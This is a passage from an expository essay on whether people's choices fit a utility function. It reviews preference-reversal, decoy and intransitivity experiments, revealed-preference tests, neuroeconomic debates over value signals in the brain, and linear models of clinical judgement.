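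The bets pay almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. In the first experiment, 173 students chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they named the lowest price at which they would sell the right to play each bet. For 73% of the students, whenever they had chosen the safe bet, they later asked a higher price for the long shot.

Suppose a student chooses the safe bet over the long shot but prices the safe bet at $3.90 and the long shot at $5. If those prices are what the bets are worth to the student, then the student prefers the safe bet to the long shot, values the long shot the same as $5, prefers $5 to $3.90, and values $3.90 the same as the safe bet. Together, these preferences imply that the student prefers the safe bet to itself. No utility function allows this, whether or not it is a sum of components and whatever the student's attitude to risk.

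Lichtenstein and Slovic ran two more experiments, one in which people gave the highest prices they would pay to play and one with real bets on a roulette wheel. The percentages below are out of the cases in which people had chosen the bet in question.

| Experiment | Chose the safe bet, priced the long shot higher | Chose the long shot, priced the safe bet higher |
|---|---|---|
| 173 students, selling prices, imaginary bets | 83% | 6% |
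| 66 students, buying prices, imaginary bets | 51% | 27% |
| 14 students, selling prices, real bets | 56% | 11% |

Carelessness does not explain the difference between the columns. If people made mistakes equally often when choosing and when pricing, the two kinds of reversal would be equally common. In the first experiment, the predicted kind occurred in 42.5% of all pairs and the other kind in 3.1%. The students were not indifferent either, because they reported equally strong preferences whether or not they later reversed them.

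Lichtenstein and Slovic think that someone who prices a bet starts from the amount they could win and adjusts it downwards, usually by too little, while someone who chooses between two bets has no such starting point. Their second experiment supports this. The larger the long shot's prize was compared with the safe bet's, the more often people priced the long shot above the safe bet, but the relative size of the prizes had no effect on which bet they chose. The amounts they could lose affected their choices but not their prices.

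In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same reversals outside the laboratory, among customers of a Las Vegas casino. Alevy and colleagues recount that the economists David Grether and Charles Plott found in 1979 that the reversals also persisted when people had proper incentives.

One could still defend a stable utility function by arguing that choices measure it accurately and stated prices do not. This has some support, since students in the first experiment priced the long shots on average $3.56 above what they pay, and priced the safe bets almost exactly right. But the defence gives up one of the two standard ways of measuring utility. Asking people what options are worth to them will give a different ranking from asking them to choose, so an analyst has to decide which ranking to believe.

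### An option that almost nobody chooses

Someone with a stable utility function who prefers car A to car B might switch to a third car if one is offered, but should never switch to B. Most theories that allow for random variation in people's choices keep a weaker version of this rule, called regularity, which requires that adding an option never raise the share of people who choose any of the original options.

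Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, tried to get 153 business students to break this rule when choosing among six kinds of product. For beer, one brand was 80 cents cheaper and the other scored 20 points higher on quality. They then added a third brand, the decoy, which was worse than one of the two but not clearly worse than the other, such as one that cost as much as the cheap brand but was of even lower quality. Almost nobody picked the decoys, but adding one made people more likely to choose the option that beat it. In one comparison, 44% of students chose car A when offered only A and B, and 66% chose it when there was also a decoy that was worse than A.

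That comparison was between different students. The effect was much smaller when 93 of them chose again two weeks later without the decoys. The share choosing the option that beat the decoy fell from 56% to 53%. Huber and colleagues suspect that many students repeated their earlier answers, which would hide part of the effect.

Later experiments have made the effect look less general. It appears reliably when a table describes each option by two numbers, as in the original study. It usually disappears when people taste the drinks or see a photograph of the hotel room. So decoys show that people lack a stable utility function for rows in a table, and it is less clear how often they matter in a shop. (What goes on in the brain when a decoy is present is a separate question.)

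Sensible people can also have reasons to care about which options are available. Huber and colleagues mention a diner who never orders the most expensive dish. If the restaurant adds a more expensive one, the diner can order the dish that used to be the most expensive. The diner's rule is stable, but under it a dish's utility depends on what else is on the menu.

### Preferences that go in a circle

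If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no utility function can represent their preferences, because A would need a higher number than itself. *Humans don't generally have utility functions*, a post on LessWrong, bases its argument on such cycles. Its main example is that people will pay more for a toaster when a more expensive one is beside it, from which the post concludes that they must value the toaster more than they value the same toaster. It gives no data on how common cycles are.

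Amos Tversky had looked for them directly in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). He used five gambles:

| Gamble | Prize | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| A | $5.00 | 7 in 24 |
| B | $4.75 | 8 in 24 |
| C | $4.50 | 9 in 24 |
| D | $4.25 | 10 in 24 |
| E | $4.00 | 11 in 24 |

People saw the chances as slices of a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to win. Tversky expected people to ignore such small differences and take the larger prize, choosing A over B, B over C, and so on. Between A and E the difference in chances is obvious, so he expected them to choose E. He tested 18 students briefly, selected the eight who seemed most likely to behave this way, and showed them each pair 20 times. Most of the eight showed the expected cycle in the options they chose most often from each pair.

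Because those eight students were selected, the experiment can show that cycles occur but not how often. Counting majorities can also produce a cycle when the student's ranking is always consistent but changes from day to day. Suppose the ranking is A, B, C on a third of the days, B, C, A on another third, and C, A, B on the rest. The student then chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time. A commenter on the LessWrong post pointed out that the same thing can happen in elections, and another compared a person to a committee whose members are each consistent.

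Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, used a stricter test for cycles. A consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the three choices "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". So even if someone switches between consistent rankings, the rates of these three choices can add up to at most 2. Rates of two thirds each add up to 2 and pass the test, while rates of 80% each add up to 2.4 and fail. They reexamined Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies of cycles in people and animals, and found that much of the evidence was compatible with consistent rankings that change over time.

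Someone can pass this test and still have cyclical preferences every day. If they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A half the time, and the reverse the other half, they will choose each option half the time in every pair, and their rates will add up to only 1.5. More importantly for utility functions, the explanation keeps preferences transitive only by letting them change. The student with three rankings maximises a utility function each day, but a different one from the day before. One commenter on the post suggested that people have utility functions that change quickly for trivial reasons, and admitted that in the long run this would be nearly indistinguishable from having none.

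### How large are the departures?

These experimenters chose their options to catch people out, so their results are little evidence of how well a utility function describes ordinary choices. A commenter on another LessWrong post, *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful*, defended the simple model because economists predict a good deal with it, such as that people buy less of something when its price rises. This is weaker support than it seems, because a limited budget can make demand fall as the price rises even if the buyer has no preferences. Someone who spends a random share of £100 on apples, half of it on average, buys about 50 apples at £1 each and about 25 at £2.

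Economists have a better test, which compares purchases at different prices. Suppose a shopper spends £10 a week on apples and bread:

| | Price of an apple | Price of a loaf | Basket bought | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | £1 | £2 | 2 apples, 4 loaves | £8 |
| Week 2 | £2 | £1 | 4 apples, 2 loaves | £8 |

In week 1 the shopper could have bought the second basket for £2 less, so they seem to prefer the first. In week 2 they could have bought the first basket for £2 less, so they seem to prefer the second. No stable utility function that rises with the amount of each good fits both purchases. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that if a set of purchases contains no such contradiction, between two baskets or through a longer chain, then some utility function of this kind fits all of them.

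Afriat also proposed an efficiency index to measure how inconsistent a set of purchases is. Suppose we count a basket as rejected only if it cost less than some fraction of what the shopper spent. The index is the highest fraction at which no contradictions remain. Here it is 0.8, because both rejected baskets cost 80% of what the shopper spent. An index of 1 means that the purchases are perfectly consistent, and 0.8 means roughly that the shopper behaves as if they wasted up to a fifth of their budget.

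In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) gave this test to 1,182 members of a Dutch household panel. Each person chose 25 times how to divide money between two accounts, each with a 50% chance of being the one that paid out. The exchange rate between the accounts changed every time. The average index was 0.88. Most people were not perfectly consistent, but they scored well above simulated people who chose at random. Richer, younger and better educated people tended to score higher. A person whose index was one standard deviation higher had 15 to 19% more household wealth, even among people with similar incomes and education, though this does not show that consistency made them wealthier.

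A person can also score high while choosing badly. Someone who always puts everything into the first account is perfectly consistent, even when the second account is just as likely to pay out and would pay far more.

Grocery purchases show how consistent people are in choices they make every week. Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, studied the food purchases of 494 American households over two years. They measured inconsistency by how much money a trader could extract from it. In the example above, the trader would buy the first basket for £8 at week 2's prices and sell it to the shopper for £10 at week 1's prices. The trader would also buy the second basket for £8 at week 1's prices and sell it for £10 at week 2's, making £4 in total on sales of £20, or 20%.

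This measure can differ a lot from Afriat's. If the basket that the shopper rejected in week 2 had cost £9.50 instead of £8, ignoring that one small saving would remove the contradiction, so Afriat's index would rise to 0.95. The trader would still make £2.50, or 12.5% of the shopper's spending. Echenique, Lee and Shum found many contradictions in the households' purchases, but on average they were worth only about 6% of spending. Some may not be real inconsistencies, because families stock up when food is cheap and eat it later.

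One reader of the post about applying utility functions to humans wondered why, if people don't have utility functions, nobody gets rich by offering them a series of trades that together guarantee them a loss. The reader's answer was that most people refuse bets that look clever. Another possible reason, based on the grocery data, is that the trades would not make much money.

These results are consistent with the reversals in the earlier experiments. The Dutch panel made 25 choices of one kind on one screen, and the households bought familiar food. Lichtenstein and Slovic's students became inconsistent when they had to price bets instead of choosing between them, and the visitors at the card market did when they could no longer compare the options. A person could have an index of 1 in the Dutch experiment and still reverse their preferences between bets. So a utility function that describes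 someone well for one kind of question may describe them badly when the kind of question changes.

Passing the test does not show that a person's values are a sum, either. Someone who buys left and right shoes only in equal numbers passes it perfectly, even though no sum represents their preferences.

### Does every agent have a utility function?

Some people think that all this evidence is beside the point because any behaviour whatever fits some utility function. One commenter on *Humans don't generally have utility functions* called the post all wrong, since one can "closely model the actions of any computable agent using a utility function". (A computable agent is one whose behaviour a computer could reproduce.) In these debates the construction goes as follows:

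U(act, situation) = 1 if the agent performs that act in that situation, and 0 otherwise

U is highest for whatever the agent does, so the agent always maximises U. This is true of the student who prices the long shot higher after choosing the safe bet, of someone with cyclical preferences, and equally of a falling stone.

But to calculate U for a new situation, one must already know what the agent will do there. A computer program could contain a complete simulation of the agent, use it to find out what the agent would do, give that act 1 and every other act 0, and then perform the act with the highest number. The program would behave exactly like the agent, but it would do so even without the step that assigns numbers, because all the predictions come from the simulation.

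An ordinary utility function is useful because it rules out some patterns of choice. If someone chooses A over B and B over C, it predicts that they will choose A over C. Ten options make 45 pairs, and a person could choose from these pairs in about 35 trillion ways. Only 3,628,800 of these, about one in ten million, follow a ranking without ties. The function with ones and zeros allows all 35 trillion, so no observation could count for or against it.

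Another commenter objected that utilities belong to outcomes, and that an act gets a number only from the outcomes it might lead to. The first commenter replied that agents don't know the outcomes when they decide, so they have to value their acts. Agents do need to compare acts, but in expected utility theory the number for an act comes from the chances and utilities of its outcomes. So if we know how much a person values £10 and £20, we can predict what they will do with a bet they have never seen.

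Defenders of the construction also value it because it puts very different agents into the same mathematical form, which lets us compare them. But a theorem that holds for everything in this form holds for every possible pattern of behaviour, so we can't learn from it how people differ from stones. To learn something about people, we have to add a restriction that the experiments can test, such as that the utilities attach to outcomes and stay the same from one day to the next.

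A utility function can assign value to acts themselves and still make predictions. If someone cares about keeping promises for its own sake, a function that gives kept promises extra utility predicts what they will do with their next promise. The toaster example is harder to handle this way, because counting "a toaster beside a more expensive toaster" as a separate outcome would remove the conflict between the two prices, but each new shop display would then need its own utility value.

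## What does the brain do when it weighs options?

A utility function can predict someone's choices without describing how they make them. In 1953 the economist Milton Friedman compared people in a market to a skilled billiards player, who plays as if they understood Euclidean geometry but may not know any. Most economists claim no more than this. Neuroeconomists, who study choice by measuring brain activity, have usually gone further and assumed that the brain computes and compares values, as Hayden and Niv (2021) observe in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*. Researchers have found many brain signals that look like values, but they disagree about what the signals are.

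### One scale for unlike goods

Choosing between £10 and £20 is easy because one is simply more of the other, but an evening at the cinema is harder to compare with an evening of tennis. On the common-currency account, the brain values every option on a single internal scale and chooses the one with the highest value. *The root of all value* (Levy and Glimcher, 2012) argues that something like this is needed in principle, because the brain must combine the values of an option's many attributes before it can compare that option with others. Other mechanisms might also produce orderly choices, so the paper treats this argument mainly as a reason to look for evidence.

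Most of that evidence comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which uses changes in blood oxygen as a rough measure of brain activity. Levy and Glimcher reviewed studies in which people chose or received money, including delayed and risky payments, and ten in which at least one reward was something else, such as food, pain relief, a good reputation or the sight of an attractive face. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the neighbouring orbitofrontal cortex, at the bottom of the front of the brain, repeatedly rose with the strength of people's preferences. They plotted the point of peak activity from each of 13 studies on one brain map, and the points lay close together. Bartra, McGuire and Kable (2013), in *The valuation system*, later combined 206 imaging studies of subjective value. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* adds pleasant smells and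 beautiful natural scenes to the rewards that these regions respond to.

But a region that responds to both money and faces might not measure them on the same scale. Suppose someone is indifferent between 10p and four seconds of looking at an attractive face. If the region represents value in a common currency, its activity should be the same for both. According to Levy and Glimcher, two studies had found this by 2012, one with money and faces and the other with money and food. They acknowledged that every experiment they reviewed included money as a reward, and that many kinds of reward remained untested.

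Even a perfect match would not prove that the brain uses the signal to choose. To show that, experimenters have to interfere with the signal. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* cites electrical stimulation experiments as evidence that the offer values represented in the orbitofrontal cortex affect choices. But *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* notes that damaging the region or switching it off has had conflicting effects, and that several other regions also carry value signals. *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* reports one of the negative results. Such results are hard to interpret because losing one region may matter little if value signals are spread over several.

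### What else the signals could be

Hayden and Niv accept that the signals exist but doubt that they are values. They define a value as a single number for an item's worth. The number is on a scale shared by food, water and free time, and it does not depend on what else is on offer. They think the brain can probably work out such numbers when it has to, but usually chooses without them. They point out that people can spend a long time deciding which tuna to buy, even though their time is worth more than the money they might save. If the brain routinely converted time and money into the same units, this trade-off should not be difficult.

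Many other things rise and fall with value. A better reward attracts more attention, makes an animal move more vigorously and surprises it more. *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category* describes two studies that used patterns of activity for one kind of good to predict people's values or preferences for another. These studies are better evidence than overlap alone, but both used only rewards, so the patterns could reflect salience (how much something matters, whether good or bad) rather than value. Punishments separate the two because a large loss is as salient as a large gain but is at the opposite end of the value scale.

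Neurons might also represent which item is on offer. Suppose a neuron responds at a different, random rate to each of three juices. There are six possible orders, so the neuron has a one in six chance of matching the monkey's ranking and the same chance of reversing it. A third of such neurons would therefore appear to track value. Hayden and Niv note that in real recordings, activity rises with value in some orbitofrontal neurons, falls in others, and does neither in most. Such coincidences are rarer in experiments with more juices. With six juices, only two of the 720 possible orders would fit.

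Changes in neural activity as an animal becomes full are better evidence that neurons track value. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology*, a review of theories about the orbitofrontal cortex, describes neurons that respond to a smell associated with a juice, and respond less once the animal has drunk its fill of that juice. The juice hasn't changed, so these neurons do more than identify it. But they could be tracking attention, which presumably falls too.

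Hayden and Niv compare the brain to a swarm of bees choosing a new home. About twenty features of a site matter, such as its size and exposure to the wind. Each scout assesses three or four of these features poorly and signals to the others how good the site seems. Sites then compete for supporters until one wins. A scientist who recorded the scouts' signals would find that they correlate with site quality, even though no bee worked out a site's overall value.

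### Evidence that would separate the two accounts

Hayden and Niv propose a test of whether the signals add up. A monkey learns that one picture means 0.05 ml of juice and another means 0.10 ml. The experimenter then shows it two of the smaller offers together, a combination it has never seen. If the neurons represent value, they should respond to the pair roughly as they do to the single larger offer. There is no reason to expect this of neurons that only recognise pictures. In 2021 Hayden and Niv knew of nobody who had run this test.

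Even if the neurons passed this test, they might represent the total volume of juice rather than its value. A more informative test would combine two different goods, such as a little juice and a little food, and compare the neurons' response to the combination with their response to a third good that the monkey likes exactly as much.

Hayden and Niv also want a value signal to stay the same when an experimenter changes preferences by some irrelevant means. People come to prefer a snack if an experimenter repeatedly directs their attention to it, though it tastes the same. Activity in the orbitofrontal cortex changes along with the preference, which Hayden and Niv count against the value account. A defender of that account can answer that the snack has become more valuable to the person. Hayden and Niv acknowledge that if we can only infer value from preferences, we have no independent way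 to tell when the two differ.

A more recent defence, Sripada's *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* (2026), no longer requires values to be present at every choice. It treats the common currency as an empirical claim that may hold in some areas of the mind and fail in others. The claim would fail wherever good evidence showed that people choose by fixed rules, or by rankings that do not reflect how much better one option is than another. Whether it holds therefore depends on how the brain gets from attributes to a choice, and three mechanisms show how much this might vary.

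### Dividing by the other options

In one well-known experiment with monkeys, orbitofrontal neurons responded weakly to a juice when the alternative was a better juice and strongly when it was a worse one. Other researchers have found responses that stay more stable when the alternatives change, but Hayden and Niv think most findings suggest that responses depend on the alternatives. *Does the brain calculate value?* (Vlaev, Chater and colleagues, 2011) describes something similar in neurons that release dopamine, a chemical involved in learning from rewards. Their activity covered the same range for small volumes of juice as for large ones.

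Divisive normalisation is a simple model of this dependence. The brain divides the value of each option by the total value of all the options, plus a constant. With a constant of 10 and a maximum rate of 100 impulses per second, a neuron's response to an option with value V is

100 × V / (10 + the sum of all the values)

Without the constant, an option seen alone would always produce the maximum response, regardless of its value. The next table shows the effect of adding a third, worse option to two others.

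| Option | Value | Response with A and B only | Response with all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| B | 40 | 40 | 32 |
| C | 25 | – | 20 |

Neurons have a limited range of firing rates, and dividing lets them use that range for the options currently available. The senses work similarly. Vlaev and colleagues give the example of a scene of only dull grey patches, in which the brightest looks white.

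Dividing every value by the same number leaves their order unchanged, but it brings A and B closer together, from 10 impulses apart to 8. The smaller gap leads to more mistakes if the responses are noisy. If each response varies with a standard deviation of 5 impulses, the brain wrongly picks B about 8% of the time when there are two options and about 13% of the time when C is present, although it almost never picks C. Adding C makes B more likely to be chosen, so the model violates regularity, as people do when there is a decoy. But any third option worth 25 would have this effect, whatever its attributes, so the model does not explain why a decoy helps the particular option that beats it. A version that normalises each attribute separately might explain this.

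The formula starts from ordinary values and so assumes that the brain has them. Hayden and Niv object that a relative signal is already the result of a comparison, while a common currency should be an input to that comparison. An observer who sees only the divided signal also cannot recover the original value, since 40 impulses correspond to a value of 40 in one column of the table and 50 in the other. Division preserves the ratio of A to B, however, so the signal still contains information about how much better one is than the other.

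### Attention and a threshold

Decision field theory, which Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend published in 1993, describes a choice as a process that takes time. The flat hunter from the beginning can illustrate it. Flat A scored +2 for location, −1 for size and −3 for cost, and flat B scored −2, +3 and −1. In a simplified version of the theory, the choice goes like this:

1. The flat hunter's attention settles on one attribute at random.
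2. The brain compares the flats on that attribute and adds the difference to a running total. Location adds 4 in favour of A, size subtracts 4 and cost subtracts 2.
3. Attention moves on, possibly to the same attribute again, and the total changes again.
4. The flat hunter takes flat A as soon as the total reaches +8, and flat B as soon as it reaches −8.

If the flat hunter attends to location, size, cost, size and cost in turn, the running total goes 4, 0, −2, −6, −8, and they choose flat B. If they attend to location twice at the start, they choose flat A after two steps. When each attribute is equally likely to get attention at each step, they choose B about 72% of the time. With thresholds of +4 and −4, they decide sooner but choose B only 61% of the time, so the theory links how long people take to decide with how consistent their choices are.

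The running total moves by −⅔ per step on average, which is a third of the difference between the two flats' totals in the plain sum. On average, then, the process computes a weighted sum, with each attribute's share of attention as its weight. If location took half of the flat hunter's attention and the other two attributes a quarter each, the average step would be +½ and flat A would be the more likely choice. Under this theory, a person's weights depend partly on where they happen to look, so an advertisement with a large map might be enough to cause this change.

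*Formalizing the fundamental Faustian bargain* applies the theory to people who chose between a manager who let them make choices and one who did not. They valued having a choice, but on a hard task most of them lost money under the first manager and made money under the second. The total moves towards the first manager whenever such a person thinks about freedom, and towards the second whenever they think about earnings.

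The theory also explains some effects of adding an option. In Sripada's example, people like two job candidates about equally. A has the better personality and B the better work ethic. Then a third candidate is added who closely resembles A. When attention is on work ethic, only B gains, but when it is on personality, A and the newcomer both gain and split the wins. B therefore keeps about half of the choices, while A's share falls to about a quarter. Explaining decoys requires a further assumption, called lateral inhibition, that the brain subtracts part of each option's running total from the others' totals, and subtracts more when the options are more alike. A decoy keeps losing to a similar but better option, so its total becomes negative, and subtracting a negative number raises the better option's total.

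Both sides claim this theory as support. Sripada calls it a common currency because the brain adds differences on unlike attributes into one total. Vlaev and colleagues call it a theory of comparison because the brain never works out what a whole option is worth by itself. They agree about the mechanism, so this part of the dispute is mostly about the word "value". But if the theory is right, researchers could not use a scanner to find a finished number for flat A before the flat hunter starts comparing, because the brain doesn't hold one.

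### Ranking against memory

Decision by sampling does without a scale even for single attributes. Vlaev and colleagues compare this kind of model to a balance that tips towards the heavier object without showing what either weighs. In this model, the brain compares one attribute of an option, such as a prize of £200, with a few amounts that come to mind from memory or from the other options. Each comparison has only two possible results, better or worse. A counter for each option records its wins, and the person chooses the option whose counter first reaches a threshold.

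Suppose the amounts that come to a person's mind are £20, £40, £50, £80, £120, £150, £180, £300, £600 and £950. A prize of £100 is larger than four of them and a prize of £200 is larger than seven, so the extra £100 adds three. Going from £900 to £1,000 adds only one, from nine to ten. The person behaves as if money had diminishing marginal utility, because small sums are more common than large ones in most people's experience. Someone who mostly remembered sums between £900 and £1,000 would show the opposite pattern.

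Vlaev and colleagues report experiments that fit this dependence on context. When people chose the value of a 50% chance of £200 from a list of £40, £50, £60 and £70, the most popular answer was £60, but when the list ran from £90 to £120, the most popular answer was £100. People may have taken the list as a hint about what a sensible answer would be, but that explanation is less plausible for another experiment, in which people received an electric shock and then offered money to avoid fifteen more. They offered more to avoid the same shock when the other recent shocks had been milder. They also offered about twice as much when they had been given 80p for that round as when they had been given 40p, although the extra 40p makes no real difference to anyone's wealth.

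The counters still do something similar to adding. If a win on rent counts as much as a win on size, over many comparisons an option's tally approaches a sum of its ranks, weighted by how often each attribute comes up. Vlaev and colleagues note that people who keep comparing options against the same background will make stable choices. Such a person would seem to have a fixed additive utility function until they moved somewhere with different rents.

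Some shortcuts avoid even this. With the priority heuristic, a person comparing two gambles looks first at the smallest amount each could pay. If the amounts differ enough, they choose on that basis alone. Otherwise they look at the probability of the smallest amount, and then at the largest amount. A strength on one attribute never compensates for a weakness on another. Sripada concedes that people who choose this way do not calculate the value of the options, but asks how they know which shortcut to use. People tend to use shortcuts when a few attributes are enough to decide, and something closer to adding up every attribute when many matter. Sripada thinks they learn what each strategy is worth in accuracy, time and effort, so they use value to choose a method even when the method itself does not calculate the value of the options.

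### Learning what to do without learning what it is worth

Reinforcement learning, the study of how people, animals and machines learn from reward, describes another way to act well without values. Suppose four actions bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. One kind of learner estimates how much each brings and picks the highest. Another, called a policy learner, becomes more likely to repeat actions that turned out better than expected and less likely to repeat the others. As Hayden and Niv explain, it may end up with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0 on the four actions. It then always takes the third action, which is as good as any, but its weights don't show that the fourth is equally good or that the second is better than the first.

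An experiment from 2015 suggests that people sometimes learn this way. Participants learned which of two options won more often, and separately which of two others lost less often. Later they had to choose between the worse of the winning options and the better of the losing ones, and they tended to choose the losing option, which had been the right choice in its own pair. Hayden and Niv's conclusion that learning values cannot explain this seems too strong, because someone who recorded how far each option was above or below the average of its pair would make the same mistake, and those records would be relative values.

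Sripada replies that a policy learner also needs a common currency, but only while learning. To judge whether an action went better than expected, the learner adds up the rewards that followed, so it has to measure food and safety on the same scale. This is correct for the standard algorithms, but it is a much weaker claim than the one neuroeconomists set out to test, because only a tendency to act may remain when the person chooses.

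A related problem arises when different systems in the brain disagree. One system might value option A at 12 and option B at 4, while a habit favors B without assigning values. These outputs have no common unit. Sripada suggests that the brain instead compares how accurate, quick and effortless each system has been. In experiments by Wouter Kool and colleagues, people relied more on effortful planning when more money was at stake, but only in tasks where planning improved the results. This pattern is predicted if people weigh the benefits of planning against the effort, but not if they simply try harder whenever the stakes are higher. Sripada regards such studies as important but not decisive.

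### Separate drives

Hayden and Niv point out that many everyday options meet different needs. A thirsty person offered an orange or a car may take the orange, and someone who needs to travel takes the car. Neither needs an exchange rate between oranges and cars, because the most pressing need settles the choice. The hypothalamus, a small structure deep in the brain, has separate circuits for feeding, drinking and mating (Kurth-Nelson, Sullivan and colleagues, 2024, *Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure*). But a body can go to only one place at a time, so the brain must resolve conflicts between needs somewhere.

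In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) used a simulation to test whether competing needs are better handled by one learner or several. An artificial creature moved around a grid with a different resource in each corner. Its internal level of each resource started at 0.5 and fell slowly with every step, and the ideal level was 5. One version of the creature had a single neural network, which learned from a single reward based on all four levels. The other had four smaller networks, with about as many adjustable parameters in total, and each learned from the level of one resource. Every network in both versions received the creature's surroundings and all four levels as input.

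At each step, every network in the second version estimated how good each move would be for its own need, and the creature usually made the move with the highest total. If going left was worth 5 for water and 1 for food, and going right was worth 2 and 3, it usually went left. This creature also used a sum, but it kept the needs apart while learning and added them only when it acted, the reverse of Sripada's policy learner.

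The creature with four networks reached stable levels sooner than the one with a single network. The single network did well only after a carefully chosen initial period of random moves, which let it discover the resources. The four networks did about as well or better with almost no such period. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that each network's pursuit of its own resource also served as exploration for the others, since a trip to find food also exposes the water network to a new part of the grid.

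Halfway through some runs, they fixed one of the levels at 20, which the creature had never experienced. The four networks kept the other three levels steady, but the single network let them drift and did not clearly recover. Part of this may be due to how the single reward combined the needs. It was the reduction in

D = √(d₁⁴ + d₂⁴ + d₃⁴ + d₄⁴)

where each d is the distance of one level from its ideal. A level stuck at 20 is 15 away from its ideal, so D is at least 225. Correcting another level that is off by 1 then lowers D by only about 0.002. By contrast, the network responsible for that level receives a full reward of 1, because its own reward is the reduction in d². The single network had hardly any incentive left to look after the other needs. In a plain sum of squares, the stuck level would have cancelled out.

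*Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), a longer study by Dulberg and colleagues, compared the two designs in a variety of simulated environments. Creatures with a separate learner for each need again explored without prompting, and they coped better with changes in their surroundings and with a growing number of conflicting needs. This advantage in learning gives a reason why a brain might keep its motives separate even if one combined measure of success would in principle be enough. It does not show that adding up needs is a bad way to judge an outcome. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review, describes the separate learners as competing when the creature selects an action, which is also how inner conflict feels to many people.

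### Why there are many drives

Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, but an animal deciding whether to eat or hide can't sense how many descendants each act will bring, and the result comes too late for it to learn from. Instead of that single goal, animals have several goals tied to things they can sense, such as hunger, thirst and danger. Kurth-Nelson and colleagues describe each of these goals as a proxy, meaning a stand-in that usually goes along with reproductive success but doesn't always. The taste for rich food served people well when food was scarce, but leads many to overeat when it is cheap. The same mismatch between proxy and reproductive success makes people vulnerable to drugs of abuse.

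They argue that having many proxies protects against the failure of any one. Somebody who eats without limit soon neglects sleep, friends and safety, and those unmet needs then draw them away from food. Together, the goals therefore track reproductive success better when they are in balance than when one takes over, as in addiction. The short commentary doesn't test this idea, but the idea fits the anatomy of the hypothalamus.

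This account explains why people have many motives better than it explains how they combine them. A sum can also keep needs in balance if each component rises more slowly as its need is met. In the simulation, a creature that is 4 units short of water gains 7 from the first unit and only 1 from the last, so another need will usually become more urgent before the creature has drunk its fill. Human goals are harder to represent this way because the set of goals changes. Kurth-Nelson and colleagues note that people adopt many different goals beyond the basic drives and make up new ones when the old ones are frustrated. A sum with a fixed set of components can't include goals that people form after it is written.

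## How well does a simple sum predict human judgement?

A weighted sum can predict a person's judgements even if the person never adds anything up, just as geometry can predict the shots of a billiards player who doesn't know any geometry. In 1960 the psychologist Paul Hoffman called such formulas paramorphic, to distinguish them from descriptions of how people think.

To find such a formula, researchers describe many cases by the same few numbers, such as test scores, and ask a person to judge each case. They then use linear regression to find the weights that bring the sum closest to the person's judgements. Most of these experiments concern matters of fact, such as a diagnosis, so researchers can also check whether the person or the formula comes closer to the truth. They usually measure how well the formula matches the person, and how well each matches the truth, by a correlation, which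 is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. Its square is the share of the variation accounted for, so a correlation of 0.8 corresponds to 64%.

### Clinicians and their formulas

*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) used ratings that 29 clinical psychologists had made of 861 psychiatric patients. The clinicians had tried to tell psychotic patients from neurotic ones using only 11 scores from a personality questionnaire. This looked like a hard test for a sum, because clinicians believed that the meaning of each score depended on the others.

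Goldberg fitted a formula to each clinician's ratings without using the actual diagnoses. On average, the formulas correlated 0.77 with the ratings. They also predicted the diagnoses slightly better than the clinicians did, with an average correlation of 0.31 against 0.28, and 25 of the 29 formulas were more accurate than the clinician whose ratings they were fitted to. The gains were small, at most 0.07. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, 72% were still more accurate than their clinicians, so the gains did not come from testing the formulas on the cases used to build them.

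An equation that Ledyard Tucker published in 1964 shows where the difference comes from. The best possible weighted sum of the 11 scores correlated 0.46 with the diagnoses, and the typical clinician's formula correlated 0.68 with that best sum. So the two accuracies are roughly

formula: 0.68 × 0.46 ≈ 0.31

clinician: 0.68 × 0.46 × 0.77 + 0.05 ≈ 0.29

The second figure differs slightly from the observed 0.28 because it is a product of averages. Clinicians lost about 0.07 by departing from their own formulas, since they get tired or distracted and may rate the same patient differently on another day. They gained back about 0.05 from departures that were correct, perhaps because they had noticed a real pattern among the scores.

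Averaging the ratings of all 29 clinicians cancelled most of the random errors. The average rating correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses, and a formula fitted to that average correlated slightly less, at 0.33. The formula had little random error left to remove, so it mainly discarded things the clinicians had got right.

### Other tasks and other judges

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, combined the results of 78 papers, which covered 259 tasks and almost 320,000 judgements. A weighted sum correlated 0.80 on average with the judgements of the person it imitated. The judgements correlated 0.55 with the truth and the formulas 0.64. (The published version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers 249 tasks from 86 papers.)

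The figure of 0.80 is probably somewhat higher than a sum would achieve on new judgements. In a quarter of the tasks, people made 25 judgements or fewer, and a formula with several weights fitted to so few judgements also fits chance variation in them. Most of the tasks were also laboratory exercises, but the average in the 48 field studies was 0.84.

The formulas' advantage over people depends on the people's expertise. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) covers 52 tasks from 35 studies, excluding studies in which people could learn from feedback. The formulas were more accurate than people in 42 of the tasks. Their average advantage in correlation was 0.12 over novices but only 0.03 over experts, and the advantage over experts could be chance.

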